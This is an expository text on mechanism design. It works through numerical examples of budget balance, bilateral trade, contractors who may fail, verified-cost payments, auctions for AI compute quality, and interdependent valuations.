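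The budget can balance exactly if the planner settles for honesty in the Bayesian sense. In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, proposed paying agents for the effect that their reports can be expected to have on others, instead of the effect that they turn out to have. Suppose agent *i* reports rᵢ and everyone else is honest. The value that the others can expect is

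ξᵢ(rᵢ) = E[ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θⱼ) ]

where E is the average over the others' states. Economists call ξᵢ the expected externality. The transfer to agent *i* is

tᵢ(r) = ξᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ξⱼ(rⱼ)

Each agent receives its own expected externality, ξᵢ, and the others pay for it in equal parts. The transfers therefore add up to zero whatever anyone reports. Agent *i* cannot influence the part it pays to the others, so it wants to maximize its own expected value plus ξᵢ, and this sum is expected welfare. The planner chooses the allocation that maximizes welfare given the reports, so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

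Suppose two users want one machine, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 to each of them. The user with the higher report gets it, and a coin settles ties. If one user reports 4, the other gets the machine half the time when they value it at 4 and always when they value it at 10, so the expected externality is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. If one user reports 10, the other never gets the machine when they value it at 4 and gets it half the time when they value it at 10, so the expected externality is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.

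If the two reports are the same, neither user pays. If they differ, the user who reported 10 gets the machine and pays the other 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. An honest rival's expected externality averages 4.25, so a user expects to receive 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 after reporting 4 and to pay 4.25 − 2.5 = 1.75 after reporting 10.

| True value | Report | Chance of getting the machine | Expected value from the machine | Expected transfer | Expected total |
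|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | +1.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 3/4 | 3 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 3/4 | 7.5 | −1.75 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | +1.75 | 4.25 |

Either way, a user loses 1.5 on average by lying.

With only two possible values, truthful reporting is best whatever the rival reports, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the machine may be worth 4, 7 or 10 to each user, each with probability one third. The expected externalities are then 6.33, 4.5 and 1.67. A user who values the machine at 10 and knows that the rival will report 4 does better by reporting 7, which still wins the machine and lowers the payment from 4.67 to 1.83. Truthful reporting remains best for a user who knows only the probabilities of the rival's values.

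The planner also has to know those odds, and the users have to agree with them. In the three-value example, the planner sets the payments assuming that a rival values the project at 4 one time in three. A user who values it at 10 but thinks the chance is more than about 43% does better by reporting 7. VCG avoids this problem because its charges do not depend on anyone's beliefs.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's formula also requires that an agent's own state carry no information about the others'. They call this requirement very restrictive and prove that, with finitely many states, a balanced scheme exists under a weaker condition on beliefs.

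*Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) extends the idea to groups whose members also act. In its example, an upstream firm can treat its waste at a cost c, which only it knows. Treatment halves the damage r to a downstream firm, which alone knows r. The cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the damage anywhere between 1 and 2. The downstream firm reports a damage s and pays the upstream firm s/2 if it treats the waste. This payment alone would tempt the downstream firm to understate the damage, so the upstream firm also pays it s²/8 for its report. The downstream firm's expected gain is then rs/4 − s²/8, which is largest at s = r. The firms make both payments to each other, so they need no outside money. The same approach can balance budgets over time, which matters for taxi dispatch.

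Pratt and Zeckhauser describe two situations in which the method breaks down. In the first, an agent's private information directly affects someone else's payoff. For example, only the polluter may know how harmful today's emissions are, and if nobody can check, it will report and act the same way however harmful they are. In the second, agents hold related pieces of information that they have not reported, so they may know more about the expected effects than the planner does.

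### A buyer and a seller who can walk away

Balancing the budget does not protect people in Cora's position. When Zeckhauser presented the paper at Stanford, he offered to sell the economist Kenneth Arrow a necktie by this method, and the audience helped estimate how much Arrow might pay. The seller names a price, and the buyer decides whether to accept it. The buyer also pays the seller the expected externality of the offer, which is the average gain a buyer can expect at that price. The seller then does best to ask exactly what the tie is worth to him, and the sale goes through whenever the buyer values it more.

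But the buyer makes the extra payment whether or not he takes the tie. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 from the sale and to make an extra payment of 1/6, so any buyer with a value below about 0.58 would rather not take part.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no change to the rules can fix this. Their theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Then no scheme can have all of these properties:

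- Honesty is incentive compatible in the Bayesian sense.
- Buyer and seller, each knowing their own value, expect not to lose by taking part.
- The scheme needs no outside money.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The proof compares the gains that the two sides must receive with the gains that trade creates. Here is the proof for values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

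1. A buyer can always copy the report of a buyer with a slightly lower value, and would keep the difference in value whenever a trade followed. To prevent this, the scheme must let a buyer's expected gain rise with their value at a rate equal to the chance of trading.
2. If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, a buyer with value b trades with probability b. The buyer with value 0 must not lose, so a buyer with value b must expect at least b²/2. The average of this over all buyers is 1/6.
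3. By the same argument, a seller with value s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
4. The two sides therefore need 1/3 between them. But the average gain from trade, counting the cases where no trade is worthwhile, is only 1/6. An outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

VCG needs exactly this subsidy. The buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, so each collects the whole gain from trade and an outsider has to fund one of the two gains. The same kind of payment left a surplus in the vote on the well. The outsider could not recover the money through an entry fee, because a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 expect no gain and would refuse to pay the fee.

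Without a subsidy, the two do best under the piano rule, trading only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. The expected gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The rule blocks seven in sixteen worthwhile trades, but those are the trades with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out how a broker would maximize profit if the two could trade only through the broker.

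| Scheme | They trade if the buyer's value is higher by | Expected gain from trade | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Any amount | 1/6 | Subsidy of 1/6 |
| Best without a subsidy | At least 1/4 | 9/64 | None |
| Broker who maximizes profit | At least 1/2 | 1/12 | Broker keeps 1/24 |

The theorem holds only if values can fall anywhere in an interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances. If it is offered at a price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to lie.

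Whether users will join also depends on who owns the object at the start. In the example of the machine worth 4 or 10, a user who owned it would refuse the expected-externality scheme, because joining would give them an expected 5.75 if the machine was worth 10 to them, or 2.75 if it was worth 4. But if each user owned half of the machine's time, staying out would be worth only 5 or 2, and both would join. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer worked out in 1987 when partners can divide a jointly owned asset efficiently in this way.

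The loss from the participation constraint disappears in a market with many buyers and sellers, but it gets worse as the group grows in a public project that everyone must agree to join.

### Payments that members arrange themselves

Ana and Ben could also pay Cora to agree. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies groups whose members, before a vote, promise to pay each other if a particular option wins. The main results concern a consensus rule, under which an option wins only if every member ranks it first. Otherwise, the group keeps a default.

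Suppose the default is not to build the well. Ana promises to pay Cora 17 if it is built, and Ben promises her 8. After these payments, Ana gains 3, Ben gains 2 and Cora breaks even, so the well can win if Cora votes for it when she is indifferent. The members need no outside money. Promising Cora more would not be stable, since Ana or Ben could offer less and she would still vote yes. Kavner proves that under the consensus rule there is always an arrangement that no group of members can profitably overturn, and that every such arrangement selects the option with the highest welfare.

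The result depends on how people react when others change their promises. Kavner assumes that when a group changes its promises, everyone else votes again in light of the new payments. If votes stay fixed instead, a member can promise to pay for another's vote and then withdraw the promise, and there may be no stable arrangement even with two people.

Members in Kavner's model have no private states. The procedure for finding a stable arrangement takes everyone's values as given, and the model assumes that members keep their promises to pay if a particular option wins. The model requires protection against coalitions instead of honest reports, so Kavner does not claim to overturn Green and Laffont's result.

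If only Cora knows what the well is worth to her, she can claim it is worth 1 instead of 5 and ask for 29. Ana and Ben can still afford that, and Cora gains 4. If Ana also claims 46 to lower her contribution, the claimed values add up to 87, which is less than the cost, and the three give up a well worth 95 to them.

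## Contractors who may fail at the task

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora agree on a well after all and need to hire someone to dig it. Each digger knows its own cost and its chance of striking water, but the group knows neither. Unlike in the earlier cases, the planner can't count on an allocation to deliver its value, because even the best digger may fail to find water.

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies a planner who wants a task done that is worth V to it. Contractor *i* knows its cost cᵢ and its probability of success pᵢ, and it bears the cost whether or not it succeeds. The planner hires one contractor or nobody, and pays only after seeing whether the contractor succeeded. Welfare includes the planner's own value, so hiring contractor *i* gives an expected welfare of pᵢV − cᵢ. In this model, contractors know only their own reliability, but *Trust-Based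 Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) extends it to contractors who report on one another.

### Why VCG rewards overconfidence

If every contractor is certain to succeed, VCG works as usual, with the planner hiring the cheapest contractor and paying it the second-lowest cost. When reliability varies, contractors can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose the task is worth 100, the work costs nothing, and two contractors have true chances of success of 0.9 and 0.6. VCG pays the winner the amount by which its presence raises the others' welfare, calculated from the reports. If both are honest, the better contractor receives 90 − 60 = 30. If it claims certain success, it receives 40. The weaker contractor can also win by claiming certainty, and would receive 10 if its rival were honest. Both therefore claim certainty, the planner chooses between them at random, and the expected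 value of the task falls from 90 to 75.

The proof that Groves transfers work assumed that the others' values depend only on the allocation and on their own states. Here, the planner's value also depends on something that only the contractor knows. Pratt and Zeckhauser's polluter caused the same difficulty, and nobody could check its report. But a planner who hires a contractor to dig a well can check whether it has water.

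Paying a fixed fee for success does not make contractors report their chances of success truthfully. A contractor with no costs and a one-in-ten chance will still claim to be certain of success, because an expected payment of a tenth of the fee is better than nothing. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (first presented at a conference in 2002), point out that the problem affects any rule whose payments are never negative. If losing contractors receive nothing, winning is never worse than losing, so a contractor with poor prospects may as well claim whatever wins it the job.

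### Replacing the claim with the result

The remedy in the 2008 paper is to keep the VCG formula but replace the winner's claimed probability with the observed result. The planner hires the contractor with the highest reported pᵢV − cᵢ, or nobody if hiring would lower expected welfare. Write W₋ᵢ for the highest expected welfare available without contractor *i*, according to the others' reports. The winner's transfer is

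- V − W₋ᵢ if it succeeds
- −W₋ᵢ if it fails

and the other contractors receive nothing. In the paper's example, the task is worth 210.

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected welfare if hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

Contractor 3 wins. Without it, the planner would hire contractor 2 for an expected welfare of 110, so contractor 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, which is the difference between expected welfare with it (129) and without it (110).

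The planner ends up with 110 whether contractor 3 succeeds or fails. If contractor 3 succeeds, the planner has a finished task worth 210 and pays 100, and if contractor 3 fails, the planner collects 110. In effect, contractor 3 buys the project for 110 and receives whatever it turns out to be worth.

No contractor gains from a false report. If contractor 1 claims to be certain of success, it wins, receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. With a true chance of one half, it loses 54 on average. If contractor 2 claims a cost of 50, it wins and receives 81 for work that costs it 100. Contractor 3 cannot improve its terms, because they depend only on the others' reports.

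### Why the new payment restores honesty

The proof for Groves transfers also works with this payment. If contractor *i* gets the job, it expects to gain pᵢV − cᵢ − W₋ᵢ. This depends on the true probability because the monitor records the actual outcome, and on the true cost because the contractor bears it. The contractor therefore wants the job exactly when its true pᵢV − cᵢ is greater than W₋ᵢ, which only the other contractors' reports can change. The planner applies the same test to the reported figures, so honest reporting gets the contractor the decision it wants and is a dominant strategy. An honest contractor never expects to lose by taking part, although it may end up losing.

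The planner can handle several independent tasks the same way, one at a time. Porter and colleagues prove that the planner then never ends up worse off than if it had hired nobody, whatever the contractors report and however their work turns out.

### What the monitor has to see

The monitor only needs to see whether the contractor completed the task. Contractor 2 has no reason to lie about its cost, even though nobody else learns what it really is.

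The monitor has to be honest, because contractor 3's transfer is 210 higher after a success than after a failure. If the contractor fails, it would gain by paying the monitor any amount less than 210 to record a success.

A contractor might also take the job and never start work. Contractor 3 would save its cost of 60 but give up a 90% chance of an extra 210, leaving it 129 worse off on average. A contractor gains by attempting the task whenever pᵢV is greater than cᵢ, which holds for any contractor that wins with an honest report. Porter and colleagues argue that the planner would not have assigned the task if skipping it raised welfare. The 2002 version extends all its results to deliberate failures of this kind. The 2008 version extends only "many" of them, because the argument may not hold when one task depends on another. Neither version covers contractors who fail out of malice or against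 their own interests.

### Contractors who cannot pay the fine

After its costs, contractor 3 gains 40 with probability 0.9 and loses 170 with probability 0.1. The scheme assumes that contractors are risk neutral. A contractor that weighs losses more than about 2.1 times as heavily as gains would turn this contract down. Porter and colleagues give another example, in which a contractor receives 170 for a successful project and pays a fine of 130 for a failed one, with an expected gain of 10. They say they do not know how to avoid such fines or minimise the risk to contractors.

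The planner has little room to reduce the fine. Suppose the planner offers contractor 3 a single contract that depends only on the other reports, and wants to hire contractor 3 exactly when the contractor would add more than 110 to welfare.

- A contractor that always succeeds and has a cost of 100 would add exactly 110. It should be indifferent to the job, since a slightly cheaper one should want it and a slightly dearer one should not. The payment for success must therefore be 100.
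- A contractor that succeeds nine times in ten and has a cost of 79 would also add exactly 110. It should be indifferent as well, so 0.9 × 100 plus 0.1 times the payment for failure must equal 79. The payment for failure is therefore −110.

The planner could instead give every contractor a lump sum large enough to cover its possible losses, but Porter and colleagues consider the cost unacceptable.

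The planner could stop a contractor from refusing to pay the fine by collecting the 110 before work starts and paying 210 on completion, but this would not help a small firm that does not have 110. Economists call a limit on how much a contractor can lose, often nothing beyond its own costs, limited liability. If the planner waives the fine, contractor 1 can profit by claiming that it is certain to succeed. It then receives 81 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected gain of 10.5 after its cost of 30. The planner would then hire a contractor that yields a welfare of 75 instead of one that yields 129.

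*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) assumes limited liability, so the planner never charges agents anything. The planner assigns several tasks to several agents and pays them only for tasks they complete. The paper looks for the scheme that maximizes the planner's profit rather than welfare, and it lets the planner choose the allocation partly at random. An agent that cannot complete any task has no reason to lie, because it would never be paid. Agents like contractor 1, which have a real chance of success but not the best one, are tempted to lie.

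### When the planner needs two tasks done

The planner's guarantee against losses fails when tasks are worth more together than apart. Porter and colleagues show this with a planner who needs two tasks, worth 3 if both are done and nothing otherwise. Only contractor A can do the first and only contractor B can do the second. Both contractors are certain to succeed, and each one's cost is either 0 or 2.

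1. If A's cost is 2 and B's is 0, doing both tasks raises welfare by 1, so the planner should hire both. It has to pay A at least 2, or A would refuse.
2. If A's cost is 0 instead, A can claim that it is 2. To keep A honest, the planner must pay it at least 2 in this case too.
3. The same argument applies to B. If both costs are 0, the planner therefore pays at least 4 for something worth 3.

The scheme from the previous example does even worse. Since nothing gets done without both A and B, each receives 3 and the planner loses 3. This proof depends on the budget rather than on failure, because each contractor can claim the whole gain, as in the sale between a buyer and a seller. Requiring only ex post honesty would not help, because the proof never relies on a contractor facing a false report from the other. If the planner is willing to bear the loss, the scheme still produces honest reports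 and the best allocation.

### When one task depends on another

Dependence between tasks causes a different problem. Suppose a parcel has to travel over two legs, and the second carrier can start only if the first one delivers. The second carrier's costs, and its chance of helping to complete the delivery, then depend on the first carrier's true reliability.

Porter and colleagues prove that when contractors may fail and one task depends on another, truth cannot be a dominant strategy if the planner must also choose the best allocation, expect no loss and keep honest contractors willing to take part. In their proof, a parcel must travel two legs. The second leg is worth 5 to the planner and the first is worth nothing by itself. Carrier A can do the first leg at a cost of 2 and the second at a cost of 1. Carrier B claims that it can do the first leg at a cost of 1, but it always fails. If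 A is honest, the planner gives B the first leg and A the second, and the parcel never reaches A. The planner cannot pay A anything, because a carrier unable to do the second leg could then collect the money by claiming to have A's abilities. Suppose A instead claims that the first leg costs it nothing and the second costs it 4. It gets both legs and must receive at least 4, since an honest carrier with those costs would refuse less. Its real cost is 3, so it gains at least 1 by lying.

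When tasks depend on each other and are worth more in combination, a planner cannot make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, even if it is willing to lose money. The proof uses a carrier that can either finish a route another carrier has started or make the delivery alone. Its choice can depend on whether the other carrier will actually complete its part, but the planner can set prices only from what that other carrier reports.

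Porter and colleagues settle for ex post honesty, and base each payment on what every contractor achieved instead of on what the others said they would achieve. In their example, a delivery is worth 20 and each leg costs 1 to attempt. Carrier 1 owns a direct route that works one time in ten and the first leg of a longer route. Carrier 2 owns the second leg. Each leg of the longer route works half the time, so the expected welfare is 3.5 for the longer route and 1 for the direct route.

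| Result on the longer route | Probability | Transfer to carrier 2 | Carrier 2's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both legs succeed | 1/4 | +18 | 17 |
| Only the first leg succeeds | 1/4 | −2 | −3 |
| The first leg fails | 1/2 | −2 | −2 |

Carrier 2 expects a gain of 2.5, but half the time it pays 2 for a failure it did not cause. If carrier 1's first leg never works but carrier 1 claims that it works half the time, carrier 2 loses 2 every time. Carrier 2 would then do better to claim that its own leg never works, so that the planner chooses the direct route. Reporting truthfully is best for carrier 2 only if carrier 1 does so too. Deliberate failure is also harder to rule out, because a contractor that fails at an early task may avoid the cost of later ones.

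*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) considers groups in which every member, not only the planner, may gain or lose from the result, so each member's value for an allocation can depend on everyone's chances of success.

### Checking costs as well as results

A monitor that sees more can remove both the large fines and the planner's losses. The idea comes from *Algorithmic mechanism design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), in which the planner pays only after it knows how long each agent took. In the paper's example, two computer owners have to complete three jobs, and the planner wants the last job to finish as early as possible.

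| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Owner 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best plan gives jobs 1 and 3 to owner 1 and job 2 to owner 2, and finishes at time 60. Each owner receives compensation for the time it actually spent, plus a bonus equal to the negative of the finishing time. The planner computes this finishing time from the owner's measured times and the other owner's declared times. Compensation cancels the owner's costs, so only the bonus matters to it. If owner 1 is honest, its bonus is −60. If it claims that job 3 would take it 200, job 3 goes to owner 2 and the bonus falls to −100. If it claims that job 2 would take it 4, it gets all three jobs, which actually take it 85, and the bonus falls to −85. If it dawdles and takes 100 on its two jobs, the bonus falls to −100.

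An owner would not join a scheme that only costs it money, so Nisan and Ronen also offer a version in which each owner's bonus is the time its participation saves. Owner 1 then receives 260 − 60 = 200 and owner 2 receives 85 − 60 = 25. The planner can shrink the bonuses to fit almost any budget and keep the incentives. Nisan and Ronen prove that without measured times, no truthful scheme can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the best one.

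Porter and colleagues adapt the scheme to contractors who may fail. After the work, the planner learns each contractor's actual cost, reimburses it, and adds a small share of the welfare achieved. In the example with V = 210, suppose each of the three contractors gets a 1% share. If contractor 3 succeeds, welfare is 210 − 60 = 150 and each share is 1.5. If it fails, welfare is −60 and each contractor pays 0.6.

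| | Payment on result only | Reimbursed cost plus 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 3's transfer after success | +100 | +61.5 |
| Contractor 3's transfer after failure | −110 | +59.4 |
| Contractor 3's worst loss, counting its cost | 170 | 0.6 |
| Planner's expected gain | 110 | 125.1 |
| What the monitor must see | Completion | Completion and cost |

Contractors who do no work also need a share, because otherwise contractor 1 would gain by lying to get the job. With a share, lying would lower its expected bonus from 1.29 to 0.75. The scheme works for combined and dependent tasks, and the planner can keep almost all the welfare by making the shares small. For the two tasks worth 3 together, two shares of 1% would leave the planner with 2.94 instead of a loss. Honesty is only ex post incentive compatible, because each contractor's bonus depends on how the others actually perform.

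With small shares, the scheme relies heavily on the cost check. A contractor that passes off one euro of private spending as a cost of the job receives the euro and loses one cent of bonus. The incentive to work hard is equally weak, so effort that the planner cannot see and reimburse may not be worth making. The planner may also be able to afford to check only some contractors.

### Payment for measured quality

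*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to services whose quality varies by degrees. It studies companies that sell access to AI language models and charge for the computation used to produce an answer. In its example, one provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 0.25 dollars or with 90% accuracy at a cost of 1 dollar. The user values each percentage point at 0.02 dollars, so the extra accuracy is worth 0.40 dollars but costs 0.75 dollars. The provider still prefers the expensive mode, because it earns 25% on its costs and the user has no better alternative. In experiments with openly available models, such markets were up to 19% inefficient.

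The remedy that Artola Velasco and colleagues propose is an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price. The winner receives the measured value of its answers minus the net value that the runner-up offered. In the example, the runner-up can offer at most 0.50, so the first provider would earn 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.65 in the cheap mode and 0.30 in the expensive one. It therefore chooses the cheap mode, even though nobody observes how much computation it uses. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that bidding honestly is a weakly dominant strategy even if the platform only estimates quality from a sample of answers, as long as the estimate is right on average. The provider would owe money only if its measured accuracy fell below 25%, which is unlikely over many answers, but a contractor with a single task could owe money after one failure.

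Some monitors can test the quality of the work instead of only recording a result that depends partly on luck. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) considers a buyer of data whose sellers privately know both their cost per sample and how noisy their samples are. The buyer chooses the seller with the lowest price per unit of information and pays it according to the runner-up's offer. The total payment does not depend on the winner's own report, but the number of samples it must deliver does. A seller that claims half its true noise level therefore supplies half as many samples for the same money. To prevent this, the buyer tests the delivered data and pays nothing if they are noisier than the seller claimed. A seller that fails the test still bears its production costs but pays no further fine.

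If the test is perfect, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. This scheme needs no fines because the data reveal the seller's state itself, whereas even an excellent digger may dig a dry hole. With a limited sample, however, simply comparing measured with claimed noise would reject honest sellers about half the time, so Hu and colleagues recommend a lenient test. They prove that a seller then does nearly as well as possible by claiming slightly more noise than its data have and raising its price to cover the remaining risk of failing. If that risk is one in twenty, the price rises by about 5%. Both the overstated noise and the price increase disappear as the buyer purchases more data.

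## A machine whose condition only one firm knows

The buyer of data could test what it received and refuse to pay for samples noisier than promised. The problem is harder when the planner must choose an allocation that depends on quality but cannot test that quality. Suppose a planner can give a machine to one of two firms. Firm 1 has run it for a year and knows its condition q, which is 0 if the machine is worn out and 10 if it is sound. The machine is worth 4 + q/2 to firm 1 and q to firm 2, perhaps because firm 1 can use the spare parts.

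| Condition | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to firm 2 | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 4 | 0 | Firm 1 |
| q = 10 | 9 | 10 | Firm 2 |

Economists call values interdependent when one agent's private state affects what the allocation is worth to another.

### Why payments based on reports fail

Write t(0) and t(10) for the transfers to firm 1 when it reports 0 and 10.

1. Suppose the machine is sound. If firm 1 is honest, it gives up the machine and receives t(10). If it reports 0, it keeps a machine worth 9 and receives t(0). Honesty therefore requires t(10) − t(0) ≥ 9.
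2. Suppose the machine is worn out. If firm 1 is honest, it keeps a machine worth 4 and receives t(0). If it reports 10, it receives t(10). Honesty therefore requires t(10) − t(0) ≤ 4.

No pair of transfers meets both conditions. Firm 2 cannot help, because it knows nothing about q.

The Groves transfer would pay firm 1 the machine's value to firm 2, calculated from firm 1's report. Firm 1 would receive 10 for reporting 10, so it would report 10 and hand over the machine even if it was worn out. As with the contractors who exaggerated their reliability, the false report changes the planner's estimate of what the allocation is worth to someone else.

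Allocating by lottery does not help either. Adding the two honesty conditions shows that firm 1 must be at least as likely to get a sound machine as a worn-out one, which is the reverse of what welfare requires. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) shows in general that, when one good is sold and its value never falls as a state improves, payments can make honesty ex post incentive compatible if and only if reporting a better state never lowers an agent's chance of winning. If the machine is equally likely to be sound or worn out, the planner does best to ignore the report and always choose firm 1. Expected welfare is then 6.5, compared with 7 under the efficient allocation.

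The planner could do better if firm 1 were unable to exaggerate. If a report of 10 had to come with a test certificate that a worn-out machine cannot get, the condition in step 2 would disappear, and the planner could pay firm 1 any amount from 9 to 10 for a sound machine and charge firm 2 the same. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) relies on a similar restriction. Its agents may be unaware of some possibilities. They can hide what they are aware of but cannot pretend to be aware of more.

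### When reports are enough

The example fails because firm 1's information matters more to firm 2 than to firm 1. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) describes two oil companies competing for a tract that only one of them has tested. That company has a lower fixed cost but a higher cost per unit of oil than its rival, so it should drill small fields and leave large ones to the rival. But the more oil the tract holds, the more the company wants it.

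Their single-crossing condition rules this out. It requires that whenever two agents are tied for the highest value, a small improvement in one agent's state raises that agent's own value by more than the other's. The condition always holds when values are private, because an agent's state then doesn't affect anyone else's value.

Suppose the firms swap values, so that the machine is worth q to firm 1 and 4 + q/2 to firm 2, and q can be anywhere from 0 to 10. The values are equal at q = 8, so firm 1 should have the machine only when q is greater than 8, which is exactly when it would buy at a price of 8. The price has to stay at 8 even if q is 10 and the machine is worth 9 to firm 2. If the planner instead charged firm 1 for firm 2's loss, as calculated from firm 1's report, firm 1 would report a little over 8 and save almost 1.

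A planner who knows neither formula can still find this price by letting each buyer's bid depend on the other's value. Firm 1 bids 10. Firm 2 bids 4 plus half of the machine's value to firm 1, for a total of 9. Firm 1 wins and pays 8, the amount at which the two bids would have been equal. With two buyers, an ordinary second-price auction would also choose the right winner in equilibrium, but with three or more it can fail. In one of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, a third buyer's information determines which of the other two should win, and an ordinary bid cannot take account of that information.

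Honest bidding is an ex post equilibrium in this auction, but not a dominant strategy. If firm 1 has a worn-out machine and claims that q is 6, firm 2 wins and pays 6 for something worth 4. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) gives this kind of overcharging as the reason not to hope for dominant strategies when values are interdependent.

### States with more than one part

The single-crossing condition is no longer enough when an agent knows several things. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) gives an example in which one bidder knows both the quality q of an item and its own cost c of using it. The item is worth 2q − c to this bidder and q to its rival, so the informed bidder should get it when q is greater than c. Quality matters twice as much to the informed bidder as to the rival, so single crossing holds.

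The informed bidder's payment can depend only on who gets the item, as with the division that wanted one machine. Let P be how much higher that payment is when the rival gets the item.

- If q = 1.8 and c = 1.9, the item is worth 1.7 to the informed bidder and 1.8 to the rival. The informed bidder should give it up, so P must be at least 1.7.
- If q = 1.2 and c = 1.1, the item is worth 1.3 to the informed bidder and 1.2 to the rival. The informed bidder should keep it, so P can be at most 1.3.

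No single payment can both make the informed bidder report truthfully and lead to the choice that maximises welfare. For the bidder, one more unit of quality offsets two more units of cost, but for welfare it offsets only one.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that this problem is general. If agents' states are independent, the planner can always choose the best allocation and make honesty Bayesian incentive compatible only if the agents' private trade-offs match society's in this way. When states have one part, a range of cases meets this requirement. When they have several parts, the requirement is met if values are private or if a particular symmetry holds. Otherwise it is met only by coincidence, and a slight change in the numbers would break the match.

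Outside money would not help, because the theorem already holds without budget-balance or participation constraints. Even weak interdependence can prevent the best allocation. In one of Jehiel and Moldovanu's examples, that allocation cannot be achieved however little one agent's information matters to the other.

The planner can still get honest reports by accepting a worse allocation. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) constructs ex post incentive compatible schemes for goods that matter only to whoever receives them, even when states have several parts.

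### Paying after the machine has been used

These impossibility results assume that payments depend only on what agents report about their states. But firm 2 will find out what the machine is worth once it uses it. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proposed choosing the allocation first and setting the transfers later, after agents have reported the payoffs they received. For the machine, the scheme works like this:

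1. Firm 1 reports the machine's condition.
2. The planner leaves the machine with firm 1 if the report is 0 and gives it to firm 2 if the report is 10.
3. If firm 2 has the machine, it uses it and reports what it was worth.
4. The planner then pays firm 1 the amount that firm 2 reported, and charges firm 2 the 10 that the machine should have been worth according to firm 1. If firm 1 kept the machine, nobody pays anything.

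| True condition | Firm 1 reports | Firm 2 reports a payoff of | Firm 1 ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing to report | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Nothing to report | 9 |

Firm 1 now does best by telling the truth in both cases. In general, the transfer to agent *i* is

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ûⱼ + hᵢ

where ûⱼ is the payoff that agent *j* reports after the allocation, and hᵢ does not depend on agent *i*'s behaviour. This is a Groves transfer with actual payoffs in place of predicted ones, much like the payment on observed success for contractors. The usual argument for honesty then applies, as long as the others report their payoffs honestly.

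Mezzetti shows that this always works, even when states have several parts. In the machine example, the budget balances if firm 1 is honest, because firm 1 receives the 10 that firm 2 pays. Neither firm loses by taking part, though firm 2 only breaks even. Firm 2 doesn't have to learn the machine's exact condition. Risk-neutral firms have the same incentives if a sound machine's earnings vary but average 10.

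### Whether firm 2 has a reason to be honest

Firm 1's honesty depends entirely on firm 2 reporting its payoff accurately, but firm 2 gains nothing by doing so, because it pays 10 whatever it reports. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this a major weakness of Mezzetti's scheme, which assumes honesty in the second stage.

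The weakness matters in practice. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to carelessly report 0, firm 1 will keep a sound machine, and neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Firm 1 could also pay firm 2 a little to report a payoff of 100, and the planner would have to cover the difference.

The remedy in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) is a penalty that gives agents a strict reason to report their payoffs honestly. The penalty is the square of the gap between the payoff an agent reports and the payoff the earlier reports imply. If firm 1 has honestly reported 10, firm 2 pays nothing extra for reporting a payoff of 10 and a fine of 1 for reporting 9 or 11.

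Now suppose firm 1 reports 10 when the machine is worn out. Firm 2 gets a payoff of 0, but would be fined 100 for reporting it. If it knows what firm 1 reported, it will report 10 to avoid the fine. Firm 1 then receives 10 for a machine worth 4 to it, so it gains by lying. Nath and colleagues therefore require the planner to keep the first-stage reports secret. They point out that Mezzetti's original scheme does not need this secrecy, because under it an agent never loses by reporting its payoff honestly.

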